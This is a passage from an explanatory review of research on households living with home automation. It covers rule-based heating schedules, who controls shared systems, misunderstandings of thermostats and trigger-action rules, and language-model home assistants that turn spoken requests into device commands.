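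Using less energy at expensive times does not always reduce total use by as much. In a large randomised trial, Harding and Lamarche (2016), in *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology*, found that households with smart thermostats and price information cut their peak use by up to 48 percent, but moved a substantial amount of it to cheaper hours. The Ontario feature did reduce use over the whole day, by 1.6 to 2.2 kilowatt-hours. This saved each household only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, and few people would track electricity prices and adjust the thermostat themselves to save that amount. But Blonz and colleagues estimate that 100,000 free thermostats with the feature could reduce demand by 8 to 11 megawatts late on a summer afternoon.

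## Households that live with rule-based automation

Like the Ontario thermostats, a home that runs on timers and trigger-action rules does not have to infer anyone's habits, so learning is not the cause of any trouble its residents have with the automation. Such a home avoids some of the Nest's problems. If a guest turns up the heating for three days, a schedule that somebody typed in does not change. Other complaints from residents of these homes also came up in the Nest interviews.

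Brush, Lee and colleagues (2011) visited 14 households that already had home automation and asked the residents about their long-term experience. In *Home Automation in the Wild*, they name four barriers to wider adoption: cost of ownership, inflexibility, poor manageability and difficulty achieving security. A system that doesn't try to learn habits can have all four problems. The residents described both good and bad experiences. All of them still had automation, and people who had given it up might have named other barriers.

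Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang (2014) reviewed existing research, industry developments and their own fieldwork, and concluded that living in automated homes had so far brought significant complexity and limited benefit.

### Ten homes in Loughborough

Much of the early research covered enthusiasts. Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin (2017), in *Learning to live in a smart home*, followed ten more ordinary households in the English town of Loughborough for nine months. They included retired people, couples and families with children, and only one participant claimed to be an early adopter. The researchers interviewed the households before installation, within two months of it, and again after six to nine months. (One household missed the second interview.)

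The homes received products that anyone could buy. One system controlled individual radiators and came with motion, door and window sensors. Another switched appliances on and off through smart plugs. In homes with a compatible boiler, a third let people control the heating and hot water from a phone. The first two also accepted trigger-action rules, such as turning off a radiator when a window is open.

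Few people wrote automation rules. Nine households set heating schedules for individual rooms, but only two wrote rules for their radiators. Several ignored the equipment for months, some because it was summer and others because they could not think what to do with it. Simon (a pseudonym), a technical specialist, said it took him months to find out where the system was useful. Rules avoid the wrong inferences a system can make about a household, but someone has to think of the rules. Participants suggested that the system could propose uses or supply templates.

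People's use of the systems also became simpler. An earlier paper from the same trial, *Smart homes, control and energy management* by Hargreaves, Hauxwell-Baldwin and colleagues (2015), examined four of the households in the first months, when three were still adding to and refining their schedules. By the final interviews, most households had stopped using timers for their lights when they were away and were checking the door and window sensors less often. Two had gone back to controlling everything by hand. Ingrid, a speech therapist, was surprised at first to find herself checking the temperatures on her phone every day. Months later she said that the system "just pottles along in the background".

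Nest owners lost interest in much the same way. A schedule that people enter themselves at least stays the same when they stop checking it, although the household's needs may change.

At the end of the trial, three households regarded the technology as a helpful part of the home. Five used it irregularly and often had a low opinion of it, and two had rejected it. The three successful households had little interest in advanced features and mostly used schedules and remote monitoring. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that these households succeeded because they had reduced the system to what suited them, but that explanation is based on only three homes. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may have persevered only because they were in a trial. The results for the other seven households may therefore look better than they would have outside one.

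Technical skill did not guarantee satisfaction. Jason, a senior IT developer, used to set his heating and leave it for six months, until the clocks changed. With the new system he adjusted it more often, and said it had "complicated our lives".

### Why family routines resist encoding

Davidoff and colleagues argued in *Principles of Smart Home Control* (2006) that families want control of their lives rather than the control of devices that engineers offer them. Hargreaves and colleagues credit the paper with setting the agenda for research on the subject. Family routines regularly break down, and people get through the day by improvising, compromising and sometimes arguing. They pursue long-term goals, such as bringing up children with certain values, and change their methods as they go. An automated schedule usually serves a narrower purpose and depends on the routine holding.

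Even a reliable family can have an unreliable timetable. Suppose that an evening schedule depends on five things happening on time, such as a parent leaving work and a child's football practice ending, and that each one does so on nine evenings out of ten. If the delays are independent, everything goes to plan on

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

of evenings, or about four a week. The family could write a rule for each exception, but somebody would have to foresee it, and a sensor would have to detect it.

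Ingrid switched her lights from her phone rather than with a timer. She and her family came home and went to bed at different times, and she said she "would be constantly having to change" a timer. She also thought the irregular pattern would look more convincing to a burglar. Of the four homes in the 2015 paper, three had automated heating schedules but only one had timers for its lights. A heating schedule is useful even if it is only roughly right, because a house takes time to warm up. There is less reason to predict when somebody will want a lamp, since it comes on at once.

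Ingrid's family had their own rule that nobody could turn the heating up unless they were already wearing at least three layers on top. This has the form of a trigger-action rule, but none of the sensors in the trial could count layers of clothing. Ingrid could also have made an exception for a child with a fever without reprogramming anything.

Lucy and her husband Keith went furthest in fitting a schedule to people. When Keith's mother, who liked a warm house, came to stay in December, they gave the bathroom seven temperature periods a day. They set it to 19°C from six in the morning, 20°C from seven and 18.5°C from eight, then 16.5°C until the evening, when it rose to 19°C before dropping to 18°C and finally 14°C overnight. They adjusted the heating in her bedroom too. But on one December morning, according to the log, the bedroom warmed so slowly that the schedule moved on to its next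 step before the room reached the first temperature. Shortly after nine that evening, when the bedroom's scheduled heating ended, somebody turned the radiator back up to 20°C by hand, and it stayed there all night.

Keith still considered the arrangement a success. His wife and his mother preferred very different temperatures, and he thought that controlling each room separately had prevented some "repressed conflict". Lucy and Keith had to remember to change the schedule back, but they knew why they had changed it and when the visit would end, information a learning thermostat could not have had.

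Some automation also removes an activity that people value. Hargreaves and colleagues point out that a system can easily turn off the lights in empty rooms, but parents then have fewer chances to teach their children not to be wasteful.

Homes without regular routines can still benefit from smart home technology. *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes* (Schulz, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Oliveira and colleagues that compared what 15 volunteer households expected with what they experienced after a year. The technology had largely delivered the comfort and convenience they hoped for, especially in homes with varied routines. This doesn't necessarily contradict Davidoff's argument, because "smart home technology" includes remote control as well as rules. People whose plans change every day may, like Ingrid, find a phone app much more useful than a timer.

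### Who configures the home and who lives with it

In the four homes that the 2015 paper describes, one person usually ended up in charge of the system.

| Household | Before the trial | Who ran the new system | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Jane, a retired couple | John looked after the technology, and Jane ran the home day to day | John | Jane had to ask him for changes |
| Henry and Louise, a retired couple | Louise controlled the heating | Henry configured it | Louise felt she had lost control, and they argued |
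| Keith and Lucy, with two children | Lucy ran the home while Keith worked away during the week | Lucy | Keith found it hard to change anything himself |
| David and Ingrid, with two children | Ingrid controlled the heating | Ingrid | David was glad to leave it to her |

In three of the homes, the system gave more control to someone who already had a lot of it. The serious conflict arose in the fourth, where the person who understood the software was not the one who had always run the heating. Hargreaves and colleagues tentatively suggest that such a mismatch leads to conflict and resistance, though one couple is too little evidence to confirm this.

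Henry and Louise began to disagree about their heating after Henry put both radiators in their large living room into a single zone during installation. When Louise felt too hot, she turned down the valve on one radiator, as she always had, but the heating did not respond as she expected because the system now synchronised the two radiators. Nothing on the valve indicated that they shared a zone. Henry wanted to change one thing a day and see what happened, while Louise wanted to be comfortable immediately. After a discussion with the researchers, the system treated the radiators separately, but the couple still argued. Once, Louise changed something by hand and Henry changed it again online, neither knowing what the other was doing. "That's just two of us," Louise said, and wondered how a whole family would cope.

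Louise complained that the computer would override what she wanted to happen in the room. Sarah, the second person who rejected the technology, lived alone but similarly said that it "would be overriding my own judgement". People can feel they have lost control to a set of rules even when no partner runs the computer and no algorithm infers their preferences.

John and Jane had no such arguments. John, a semi-retired engineer, kept a list of features he wanted to try, and one of his first schedules warmed the towel rails in the morning because Jane liked warm towels. But Jane could get what she wanted from the system only through him. "If anything happened to John I would be in deep trouble," she said, because she did not think she could control it herself.

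John came home one day to a note from his pregnant daughter, who was visiting with her five-year-old, that read, "Please put the heating on because I'm freezing!" The researchers suggest that the visitors either did not realise they could override the system or were reluctant to interfere with it. The Californian Nest owner's thermostat, by contrast, learned from a change he made for his own pregnant daughter's visit. John's system could not have learned a habit from such a change, but it gave guests no obvious way to turn up the heating for an afternoon.

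Children had still less say. Keith and Lucy bought an extra radiator control so that their older son could adjust his own room by hand, but they kept both boys out of the online system, fearing the boys would play with it when they were out. Room-by-room control also let Ingrid supervise her sons. She often checked their bedrooms on her phone because the temperatures there "keep going high", although nobody had programmed them to.

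*Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* describes a technical "guru", commonly a man, who brings the devices into a home, maintains them and introduces them to everyone else. Hargreaves and colleagues cite Mennicken and Huang's earlier field study of how people develop smart homes and live in them, *Hacking the Natural Habitat* (2012), for the different roles that household members take. The Loughborough homes fit the guru description only in part. A man with some interest in computers had usually signed the household up, but the main user tended to be whoever was at home most. In five homes this was the most technically capable person, in three somebody else, and in two nobody felt particularly capable.

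People thought of a system as belonging to the computer where somebody had first set it up, even though other computers could reach it, and this kept some of them from using it at all. Simon's wife, Sally, was sceptical while the controls were on his computer, but she checked the heating app almost daily once she had it on her own phone. Ingrid's mother already struggled with the television when she visited, and said of her daughter's plans for more devices that "it will be the whole house we can't use!"

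### Both sides of a shared home

The Nest interviews included few people other than the main user. Schulz and colleagues also wanted to hear from other household members, so they recruited 35 people from 16 homes in Germany, with at least two from each home. They distinguish the primary user, who buys, sets up and mainly controls the technology, from secondary users, who are everyone else in the home. Participants filled in notebooks over at least two weeks, with tasks such as marking the devices on a floor plan, and 14 people from eight of the homes gave follow-up interviews.

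In their floor plans, secondary users mostly marked where each device was, while most primary users also drew the connections between devices. This suggests that the two groups had different mental models of the system. Someone who thinks of the devices as separate is less likely to work out why opening a window turned off a radiator.

When asked which devices were easiest and hardest to handle, primary users talked about installation, while secondary users talked mostly about everyday use. One secondary user found everything easy to operate because somebody else had thought it through, but would have found every device too complicated to configure. "I'm the one who just uses it," the user wrote. Schulz and colleagues got few answers about everyday difficulties, although earlier research had found many. They suspect that secondary users played down their own experience because they saw their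 role as less important.

The two groups also disagreed about what makes a home smart. Secondary users valued controlling things by voice or phone, but several primary users thought this hardly counted. One father said his children asked the speaker for songs and stories all the time, but this was "not exactly a smart home". He preferred things that ran by themselves, such as a rainwater pump that switched off after an hour in case somebody forgot it. Another man was annoyed that his girlfriend would repeat a voice command five times while sitting almost next to the switch. He thought she was failing to use the system properly, but she may have found his automations less useful than he did.

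A rule can also affect people who never agreed to it. One secondary user went to the kitchen at night when she was hungry and felt that the camera was following her, even in the dark. Other people found the same technology reassuring or fun. A man who worked shifts said his partner felt better at night with the alarm on, and the couple used their cameras mainly to watch their cats.

These findings largely confirm what Hargreaves and colleagues saw a decade earlier, but several of the German secondary users had come to like the technology. One first insisted that she could manage perfectly well without it, and later called it a relief. However, everyone in the study had lived in a smart home for at least a year, and households like Henry and Louise's would have dropped out long before that. The researchers recruited through a smart home provider's Facebook group, and two of the four worked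 for Robert Bosch, which sells smart home products. Although they designed the study to hear from secondary users, they found this hard because these participants wrote less and often referred to their partner's answers.

The issue was still open in 2026. In their review of heating research, Korus-Du and colleagues list four tensions designers face, including those between personalisation and negotiation and between automation and agency. A system that closely fits one resident's preferences may leave the others with more to negotiate. Korus-Du and colleagues also warn that relying too heavily on automation can increase the work of looking after a household, as it did for Jason.

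### Hobbies, Sabbaths and willing surrender

Some people are very happy with their automated homes. When Sally and Simon's heating control had a minor fault, she said they were "a bit lost without it". Others most enjoy building the system. One man in the German study added sensors to his heat pump because the manufacturer gave customers no way to see whether it was running at the right times, and at first he checked the data every day. He did this partly to save energy and partly for the technical challenge. Takayama and colleagues' *Making Technology Homey* (2012) is about this kind of satisfaction and the meaning people find in automating a home, which measuring comfort or gas use would miss.

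The hobbyist's partner may instead be pleased that the system makes the hobbyist happy. When the interviewers asked one woman what the smart home was for her, she laughed, called it her husband's hobby and said she was glad it made him happy. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier research in which secondary users deliberately kept their distance to avoid interfering with a partner's hobby. When nobody in such a home complains, it may be more out of affection for the person who built the system than approval of the system.

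Many Orthodox Jews do not switch electrical devices on or off during the Sabbath, so they set their lights and appliances beforehand. Woodruff, Augustin and Foucault studied these households in *Sabbath Day Home Automation* (2007). The residents willingly let a set of rules run the home and do not intervene, whereas Louise and Sarah resented living this way.

The circumstances are different, though, because the household chooses the settings itself, for a purpose it believes in, and everyone knows when the arrangement will begin and end. Nobody intends to override a rule on the day, so people don't argue over who may do so. The rules have to be right in advance, because a mistake may last until the Sabbath is over.

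Even rule-based automation can influence the people who live with it. Strengers (2013), as summarised by Hargreaves and colleagues, draws on the Sabbath study to show that people can take a scheduled device as a moral judgement on what they are doing, and may change their routines to fit it. If the lights go out at eleven, for instance, someone still reading may feel they ought to be in bed. A family that keeps one day a week for religious observance may welcome that sort of discipline. Jason did not want it from his radiators: "We shouldn't react to the system, the system should react to us."

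## Experiments on how people understand rules and explanations

People misunderstood thermostats long before thermostats could learn. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) used interviews with Michigan residents to infer two theories of what the dial does. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace runs at the same rate whenever it is on. Heating engineers consider this theory simplified but essentially correct. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls the flow of water.

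Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, gave the clearest account of the valve theory. He compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal and said that when he was cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down. He also felt that this was a little sinful and that he ought to choose the final setting and wait. An ordinary furnace does not warm the air any faster at a higher setting.

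### The thermostat as a valve

Two of the 12 people in Kempton's detailed interviews held the valve theory in full, and at least three more held part of it. Kempton also cites a study of 38 new houses in Wales, where 62 percent of residents thought a cold house would reach the desired temperature sooner if the thermostat was turned all the way up. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24 and 46 percent would have turned the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. From these small samples, Kempton made an informed guess that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

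The valve theory often leads people to do sensible things. One woman's husband, who held the feedback theory, insisted that turning the heating down from 65 to 55°F saved no fuel, because the furnace would have to warm everything in the house again. A simple heat balance shows his mistake. Let $T$ be the indoor temperature, $T_{out}$ the outdoor temperature, $k$ the heat the house loses per hour for each degree of difference, and $C$ the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. Between two moments, the furnace has to supply

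$$Q = k\int (T - T_{out})\,dt + C\,(T_{end} - T_{start}).$$

If the house starts and ends at 65°F, the second term is zero. Reheating does take fuel, but the furnace saved the same amount while the house was cooling. Only the first term is left, and it is smaller when the house is cooler. If it is 35°F outside and the indoor temperature averages 60°F overnight instead of 65°F, the furnace supplies about 17 percent less heat. A valve theorist reaches the right conclusion without any of this, because a lower setting means less heat. (The husband might have been right about a house with a heat pump, if recovering from a setback brought on an inefficient backup heater.)

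People who follow the valve theory also turn the dial up in colder weather, which helps in houses where some rooms get cold before the one with the thermostat. Even Bill's burst of high heat has some merit, because a person who comes into a cold house still feels cold when the air has reached its usual temperature but the walls and furniture have not. However, the valve theory requires frequent adjustments, and people waste energy if they forget to turn the dial back. Kempton was unsure whether converting everyone to the feedback theory would save energy, because some converts might stop turning the heat down at night.

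Behavioural evidence is less direct. Automatic devices had recorded hourly thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses for two years. In one house, the setting changed mostly at waking, around noon and in the evening. In another, it changed at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake, and ranged from 61 to 85°F. Kempton suspected that the residents of the second house held a valve theory, but he could not interview them and acknowledged that a couple arguing over the temperature could produce the same record. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* examined the same question using 12 months of radiator settings from 47 flats. About a quarter of the households hardly touched their controls, so it was impossible to infer from their records which theory they held.

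Learning thermostats are therefore not the only cause of confusion about heating, but they can make its effects worse. Someone who turns an ordinary thermostat to 80°F to warm a room to 70°F does no harm if they turn it back in time. A learning thermostat may record 80°F as a preference. Nest's patented method of grouping adjustments made close together might discard that setting, but only if the person turns the dial back soon enough.

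### Events, states and actions that persist

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, show that the plain wording of trigger-action rules obscures two distinctions, though it makes a rule look easier to understand than a thermostat.

The first is between events and states. An event, such as the doorbell ringing or the temperature dropping below 50°F, happens at a particular moment. A state, such as the temperature being below 50°F, stays true for a while. If This Then That (IFTTT), a popular online service for writing rules, avoided the problem by accepting only single events as triggers. But this ruled out useful combinations, such as sending a message when a sensor detects motion while the owner is away.

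The second distinction is how actions end. Sending an email finishes immediately. Brewing coffee takes a few minutes and then stops by itself. Switching on a light or setting a thermostat is a sustained action, meaning its effect lasts until a person or another rule changes it.

Read literally, the rule "if it is raining and I arrive home, close the window" combines a state with an event, but people could easily mean something else. Suppose the owner gets home at 5 p.m. on two different days. The rain starts at 3 p.m. on the first day and at 6 p.m. on the second, and it lasts all evening on both.

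| How the system treats the two triggers | Rain at 3, home at 5 | Home at 5, rain at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving is an event, raining is a state | Closes at 5 | Stays open |
| Rain starting is an event, being home is a state | Stays open | Closes at 6 |
| Both are states, and the window closes once both are true | Closes at 5 | Closes at 6 |
| Both are events, and must happen at the same moment | Stays open | Stays open |

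Most people would probably want the third reading of this rule, although the wording matches the first. Even so, the window stays open from 3 to 5 p.m. on the first afternoon, with nobody there to close it. A simpler rule that closed the window whenever rain started would have kept the floor dry.

Closing a window is a sustained action, so the window will not reopen when the rain stops unless a second rule opens it. If a child opens the window at seven, while it is still raining, it stays open under the third reading. A person who thinks the rule applies for as long as it rains would expect the window to close again.

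### Writing rules that do what people want

*Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home* (2014), by Ur and colleagues, offers encouraging evidence that ordinary people can write rules. Participants listed things they would like a smart home to do, and every behaviour that needed programming could be expressed as triggers and actions. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023), in *Language and Temporal Aspects*, report that 77.9 percent of the behaviours in Ur's collection needed only one trigger and one action, while 16.9 percent needed several triggers. Ur and colleagues then had 226 people build specified rules in an interface like IFTTT's that allowed several triggers and actions. According to Huang and Cakmak, participants got about 80 percent of the rules right.

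Huang and Cakmak's own results are less encouraging, because the two researchers varied the types of trigger and action. They ran two online studies with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Few participants had heard of IFTTT, and about half had never programmed.

In the first study, 60 people read rules and chose when each action would start and stop. When a single event triggered the rule, 75.8 percent of answers had the action start as soon as the event occurred. When the trigger was a state, only 36.7 percent had it start as soon as the state became true. Many people thought that under a rule for "between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", the action could happen at any time in that hour. Participants agreed much more about rules that combined one event with one state, and 85 percent of those answers matched the researchers' interpretation.

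People had more trouble with rules that combined two events. The researchers asked about a rule that acts "if it turns 10:00 am and the doorbell rings". The two events would have to happen at exactly the same moment, so the rule would almost never work, but only about 7 percent of people said that the action would not occur. Just over half expected the rule to require exact timing, apparently without seeing this as a problem. Others expected it to allow one or five minutes either side of 10:00, as a person would if asked to listen for a visitor at that time.

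People also disagreed about when a light would go off. If an event had turned it on, 56 percent said that it would stay on. If the trigger was a state, such as rain, only 33 percent did. (The paper's text misprints the second figure as the share who expected the light to go off, but its chart makes the meaning clear.)

In the second study, 42 people created rules themselves. Three of the tasks show how much the difficulty varied.

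| Task | What it required | Result | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an email if anyone is in the house while everyone is at work | An event and a state | 30 correct | Leaving out the working hours (8 people) |
| Send yourself an email on days when you get to work by 9:00 | An event and a state | 12 correct | Combining two events, arriving and 9:00 (21 people) |
| Keep the heating off unless it is below 40°F outside, then set it to 72°F | One rule to turn it on and one to turn it off | 6 wrote both rules | Writing only the rule to turn it on (27 people) |

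Half of the participants wrote a punctuality rule that would send nothing to someone who arrived ten minutes early. The heating mistake would be more expensive, because after one cold morning the thermostat would hold 72°F into the spring, even though the instructions were to keep it off as much as possible.

After creating rules, the participants answered questions about new ones. One rule unlocked the front door for ten seconds "if the doorbell rings and the time is 3:00 pm", and 28 of the 42 said they would use it to let in visitors they expected at three. About half of those 28 thought it would work only at exactly 3:00, and most of the rest allowed a minute. Visitors are rarely that punctual, but a more flexible rule would also unlock the door for any stranger who rang around then.

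Huang and Cakmak's conclusion that creating rules does not correct people's mental models may be too strong. In the second study, 93 percent of people knew that a light switched on by an event would stay on, compared with 56 percent of answers in the first. For a sustained action triggered by a state, the figure rose from 33 to 64 percent. Practice might explain part of the improvement, but the studies asked different people different questions, and the second questionnaire gave a hint by asking what would happen to the light "if this is the only rule". The two studies can't separate these explanations, but they show that many misunderstandings remain after people have written five rules.

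### Choosing better words

Huang and Cakmak propose several remedies. A system could warn people who combine two events, or offer to create a second rule that reverses a sustained action. It could also replace "if" with "when" for events and "while" for states. They did not test these ideas, but other researchers have tested the change in wording.

Andrao and colleagues gave 24 everyday scenarios to Italian speakers with no programming experience, and analysed the sessions of 11 of them. Half of the scenarios called for a single action in response to an event, and half for a continuing action. For example, one action was "close the window immediately", to stop rain entering the house, and another was "keep the umbrella open", to keep clothes dry. Participants chose a conjunction and a verb form from two menus and explained their choices aloud.

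Participants clearly understood "as soon as" to mean a moment and "while" to mean a stretch of time, but "if" and "when" were ambiguous. They usually found a rule easier to understand when the trigger came first, though they sometimes preferred to begin with the action because it was the main point. The study was small and in Italian, so it cannot show how many errors a different wording would prevent in English. It does cast some doubt on Huang and Cakmak's suggestion of "when" for events. However, Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found that "when" and "while" helped people distinguish events from states if a rule used both, so "when" may be clearer when it contrasts with "while".

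The same work by Zancanaro and colleagues also provides some evidence that telling people how the system evaluates rules helps them pick out rules that would not produce the desired result. In *TAPping into Mental Models with Blocks*, Rough and Quigley (2017) tried to prevent mistakes with an editor in which people assemble rules from visual blocks that restrict what they can combine, but they still observed slips. An editor can block combinations that never make sense, but it cannot detect that someone wanted the heating to go off again.

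*Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes* (Nandi and Ernst, 2016) describes a tool for fixing rules that have too few triggers. The tool analyses a rule's actions to determine which triggers it needs. This could catch some omissions without the user having to understand them, as long as the actions contain enough information to identify the missing triggers.

### A smart lock and other faults

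A rule that people understand on its own can become unpredictable when combined with others. One feature of a smart lock might keep the door locked for security while another unlocks it for convenience, and the system has to choose one. Software engineers call this feature interaction. *Locked or Not?* (2017), by Svetlana Yarosh and Pamela Zave, examines people's mental models of one method for resolving such conflicts.

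In *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, Yarosh recounts a study about a door lock with four features and three rules that determined which feature prevailed. In one scenario, a person drives home with a car full of shopping and is still carrying it in five minutes later. When asked whether the door would be locked, 87 percent of participants gave the wrong answer. Nobody got every question in the study right, though a lawyer came closest.

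The 87 percent applies to a single question, perhaps the hardest, so it is not an overall error rate. The direction of the mistakes is more informative. Yarosh found that people expected an automated lock to favour keeping the door locked, even where leaving it unlocked would be more convenient and closer to how an ordinary lock behaves. This mistake is dangerous because people may go to bed with the door unlocked, whereas they would discover the opposite mistake on reaching the door.

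Littman, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of bug, involving timing, the order in which rules run and mistaken expectations. They asked 153 people online to predict what prewritten rules would do, and half of the rules contained a bug. For most of these classes, people made worse predictions when a rule had a bug. A household that reads through its rules to find the cause of a problem is therefore likely to have the most difficulty with the faulty ones.

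### Explanations and the sense of control

A system could explain itself when something puzzling happens. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested this in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. A "why" explanation gives the reason the system did something, for example that the heating is off because nobody has moved for two hours. A "why not" explanation gives the reason it did not do something else, for example that the heating has not come on because nobody is due home until six.

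More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour and automatically generated explanations, then took a test on how it worked. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and greater trust. "Why not" explanations left people with a poorer understanding, although they still performed adequately. This is a drawback for home automation, because a person in a cold house usually wants to know why the heating did not come on.

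The participants received explanations as part of the experiment, so the results support the content of Yang and Newman's incidental intelligibility more than its premise that people will absorb explanations while doing other tasks. The increase in trust also helps only if the system is working properly, since a household whose thermostat is cooling an empty house would be better off trusting it less.

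People may understand a system and still not control it. Barkhuus and Dey's *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control Away from the User?* (2003) compared three levels of autonomy in mobile phone services. With personalisation, people specify in advance how the phone should behave. With passive context-awareness, the phone detects a change and lets them decide what to do, for instance by offering to reset its clock in a new time zone. With active context-awareness, the phone resets the clock by itself.

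People felt less in control with both kinds of context-aware service than with personalisation, but they preferred the context-aware services. Barkhuus and Dey conclude that people will accept a lot of autonomy from a service if it is useful enough to make up for the loss of control.

The results for passive services seem to conflict with those for ThermoCoach, whose suggested schedules gave people a sense of control. But ThermoCoach prompted people only once, while a phone that offers a choice whenever the context changes keeps controlling when people have to think about it. The risks also differ, since a wrong clock is much easier to fix than a night in a cold house.

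### Turning recorded behaviour into rules

Most of these experiments assume that a person writes the rules. Researchers have also synthesised rules from traces of behaviour, as *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Senft, Zinn and colleagues, 2021) notes. *Trace2TAP* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this using time-stamped logs of sensor readings and of when people switched devices by hand. The system searches for rules that would have reproduced the manual actions, then groups and ranks them so that people can choose which to use. If someone later reverses a rule's action, the system proposes a modified version of the rule.

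Two common measures of such a rule are precision, the share of its actions that match what the person did, and recall, the share of the person's actions that it would have performed. Suppose that somebody enters an office on 25 mornings and switches on a lamp on 20 of them, and also switches it on 20 times later in the day. For the rule "when the door opens in the morning, turn on the lamp",

$$\text{precision} = \frac{20}{25} = 80\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{20}{40} = 50\%.$$

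The system cannot determine from the numbers whether the person would want the rule. Five unnecessary activations would hardly matter if the rule turned on a lamp, but would be unacceptable if it unlocked a front door.

Zhang and colleagues developed the ranking and the display through trials in ten offices, then tested the system in seven more. Participants often selected rules near the top of the ranking, but their priorities differed, and they sometimes chose rules with worse precision and recall. This supports showing people several candidates instead of automatically installing the one with the best score. But the evidence comes from a few offices, where nobody sleeps and the devices and routines are simpler than in a family home.

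Asking for approval lets people reject a rule based on one-off adjustments, but they have to understand the rule to make a good decision. In Huang and Cakmak's second study, 15 of the 42 participants thought that "if it is snowing, then turn the thermostat to 75 degrees" would turn the heating off when the snow stopped. They could approve that rule and get a different result from the one they expected. The same could happen with a rule that a language model wrote from a spoken request. A list of what the proposed rule would have done over the past week, including when the heating would have gone off, might reveal the misunderstanding better than another sentence explaining the rule.

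### From short tasks to life at home

Online experiments like Huang and Cakmak's are good at isolating misunderstandings because everyone sees the same rule, the researchers know exactly what it would do, and no one else in the household has changed the settings. Interviews at home rarely allow such a controlled comparison. The high error rates are therefore good evidence that common wordings give people different ideas of what a rule does, at least when they first see it.

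Participants in these experiments also didn't have to decide what to automate, which many households find the hardest step. Huang and Cakmak acknowledge that the behaviours were not the participants' own ideas. In Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues' *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs* (2021), families tried a toolkit at home for six weeks. Even with extensive help, they struggled to identify needs for automation, except for social ones, which came up in every family. In Loughborough, only two of the ten households wrote rules for their radiators. A success rate of 80 percent on prepared tasks is therefore weak evidence of how many families would have a use for the skill.

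In other ways, the experiments may understate people's ability, because at home a person can try a rule, see the light stay on and add another rule to turn it off. Senft and colleagues had ten people program a robot for light manufacturing tasks, adding one trigger and action at a time while the program was running. Participants with little programming experience built working programs, and reported that seeing partial programs run helped them find solutions and form a mental model. However, the robot was in front of them and its mistakes were obvious, whereas a rule that heats an empty house may go unnoticed for months.

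Contrary evidence does not always change a person's mental model. Bill had heard his parents' furnace switching itself on and off during the night, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that a thermostat works like a valve. He decided that some thermostats must be more sophisticated than others, and kept the valve theory for the rest. During the interview he worked out part of the feedback theory, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Three other people told Kempton that they had repeatedly failed to persuade a spouse that turning up the dial would not heat the house faster. Kempton was more hopeful about letting people see the heating system work, citing other data in which people who could see how it operated chose the feedback theory on their own.

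## Home assistants that act on remembered habits

Voice assistants used to need fairly exact commands. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells Apple's Siri "Party begins and let all the guests in!" and gets a list of web search results. An assistant built on a language model can work out that the request might involve the front door, the lights and some music. It can also store past requests and use them later, so, like learning thermostats before it, it has to distinguish habits from one-off adjustments, but for every device in the house.

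### Acting, proposing and waiting to be asked

Current products differ in how they use the habits they infer. Owners of the fourth-generation Nest thermostat can choose whether Smart Schedule acts on an inferred habit or only suggests a change. They can also view and edit the schedule, and turn learning off.

Amazon's Alexa offers a similar choice for other devices. Its Hunches feature, introduced in 2018, detects when a device is not in its usual state, such as a light still on at bedtime, and offers to change it. Since 2021, owners have also been able to let Alexa act on some hunches without asking.

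Alexa+ and Gemini for Home are language-model assistants that Amazon and Google began to release in 2025. They let people create a trigger-action rule by describing it in ordinary words instead of building it in an app. Because the person asks for the rule, the assistant doesn't have to infer a habit, but it does have to interpret the request. The person may expect the rule to do something different from what it does, as many participants in the experiments on rules did.

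### From a request to a set of commands

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, a home assistant built for research, in enough detail to show how it handles a request. Suppose somebody says, "Make the bedroom ready for sleep."

1. IoTGPT compares the request with earlier ones in its memory. If it finds a close match, it reuses the stored plan and skips some of the later steps.
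2. Otherwise, it fetches a list of the connected devices, and a language model breaks the request into smaller tasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a light.
3. The model turns each task into device commands. It leaves a blank for any value the person did not give, such as the temperature.
4. It fills the blanks from the preferences stored for sleeping, for example with 20°C. If there are none, it uses a cautious default and marks the choice for review.
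5. IoTGPT tries the commands in a simulated copy of the home. If one fails, the model receives the error message and revises that part.
6. The person can review the plan and correct it in ordinary words. The commands then go to the real devices, or, if the request was for a rule, the rule waits for its trigger.

The preferences in step 4 come from a log of past commands. Periodically, perhaps once a day, a language model summarises the log as a preferred level for each of six properties: temperature, brightness, humidity, noise, air quality and security. It keeps separate levels for activities such as sleeping and exercising. Because the levels aren't tied to particular devices, IoTGPT can use a preference for cool air learned from the air conditioner to set the speed of a fan.

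Preferences can also add steps to a plan. If the log suggests that a user cares a lot about security, IoTGPT may include locking the windows in the bedtime plan even though the user did not ask for it.

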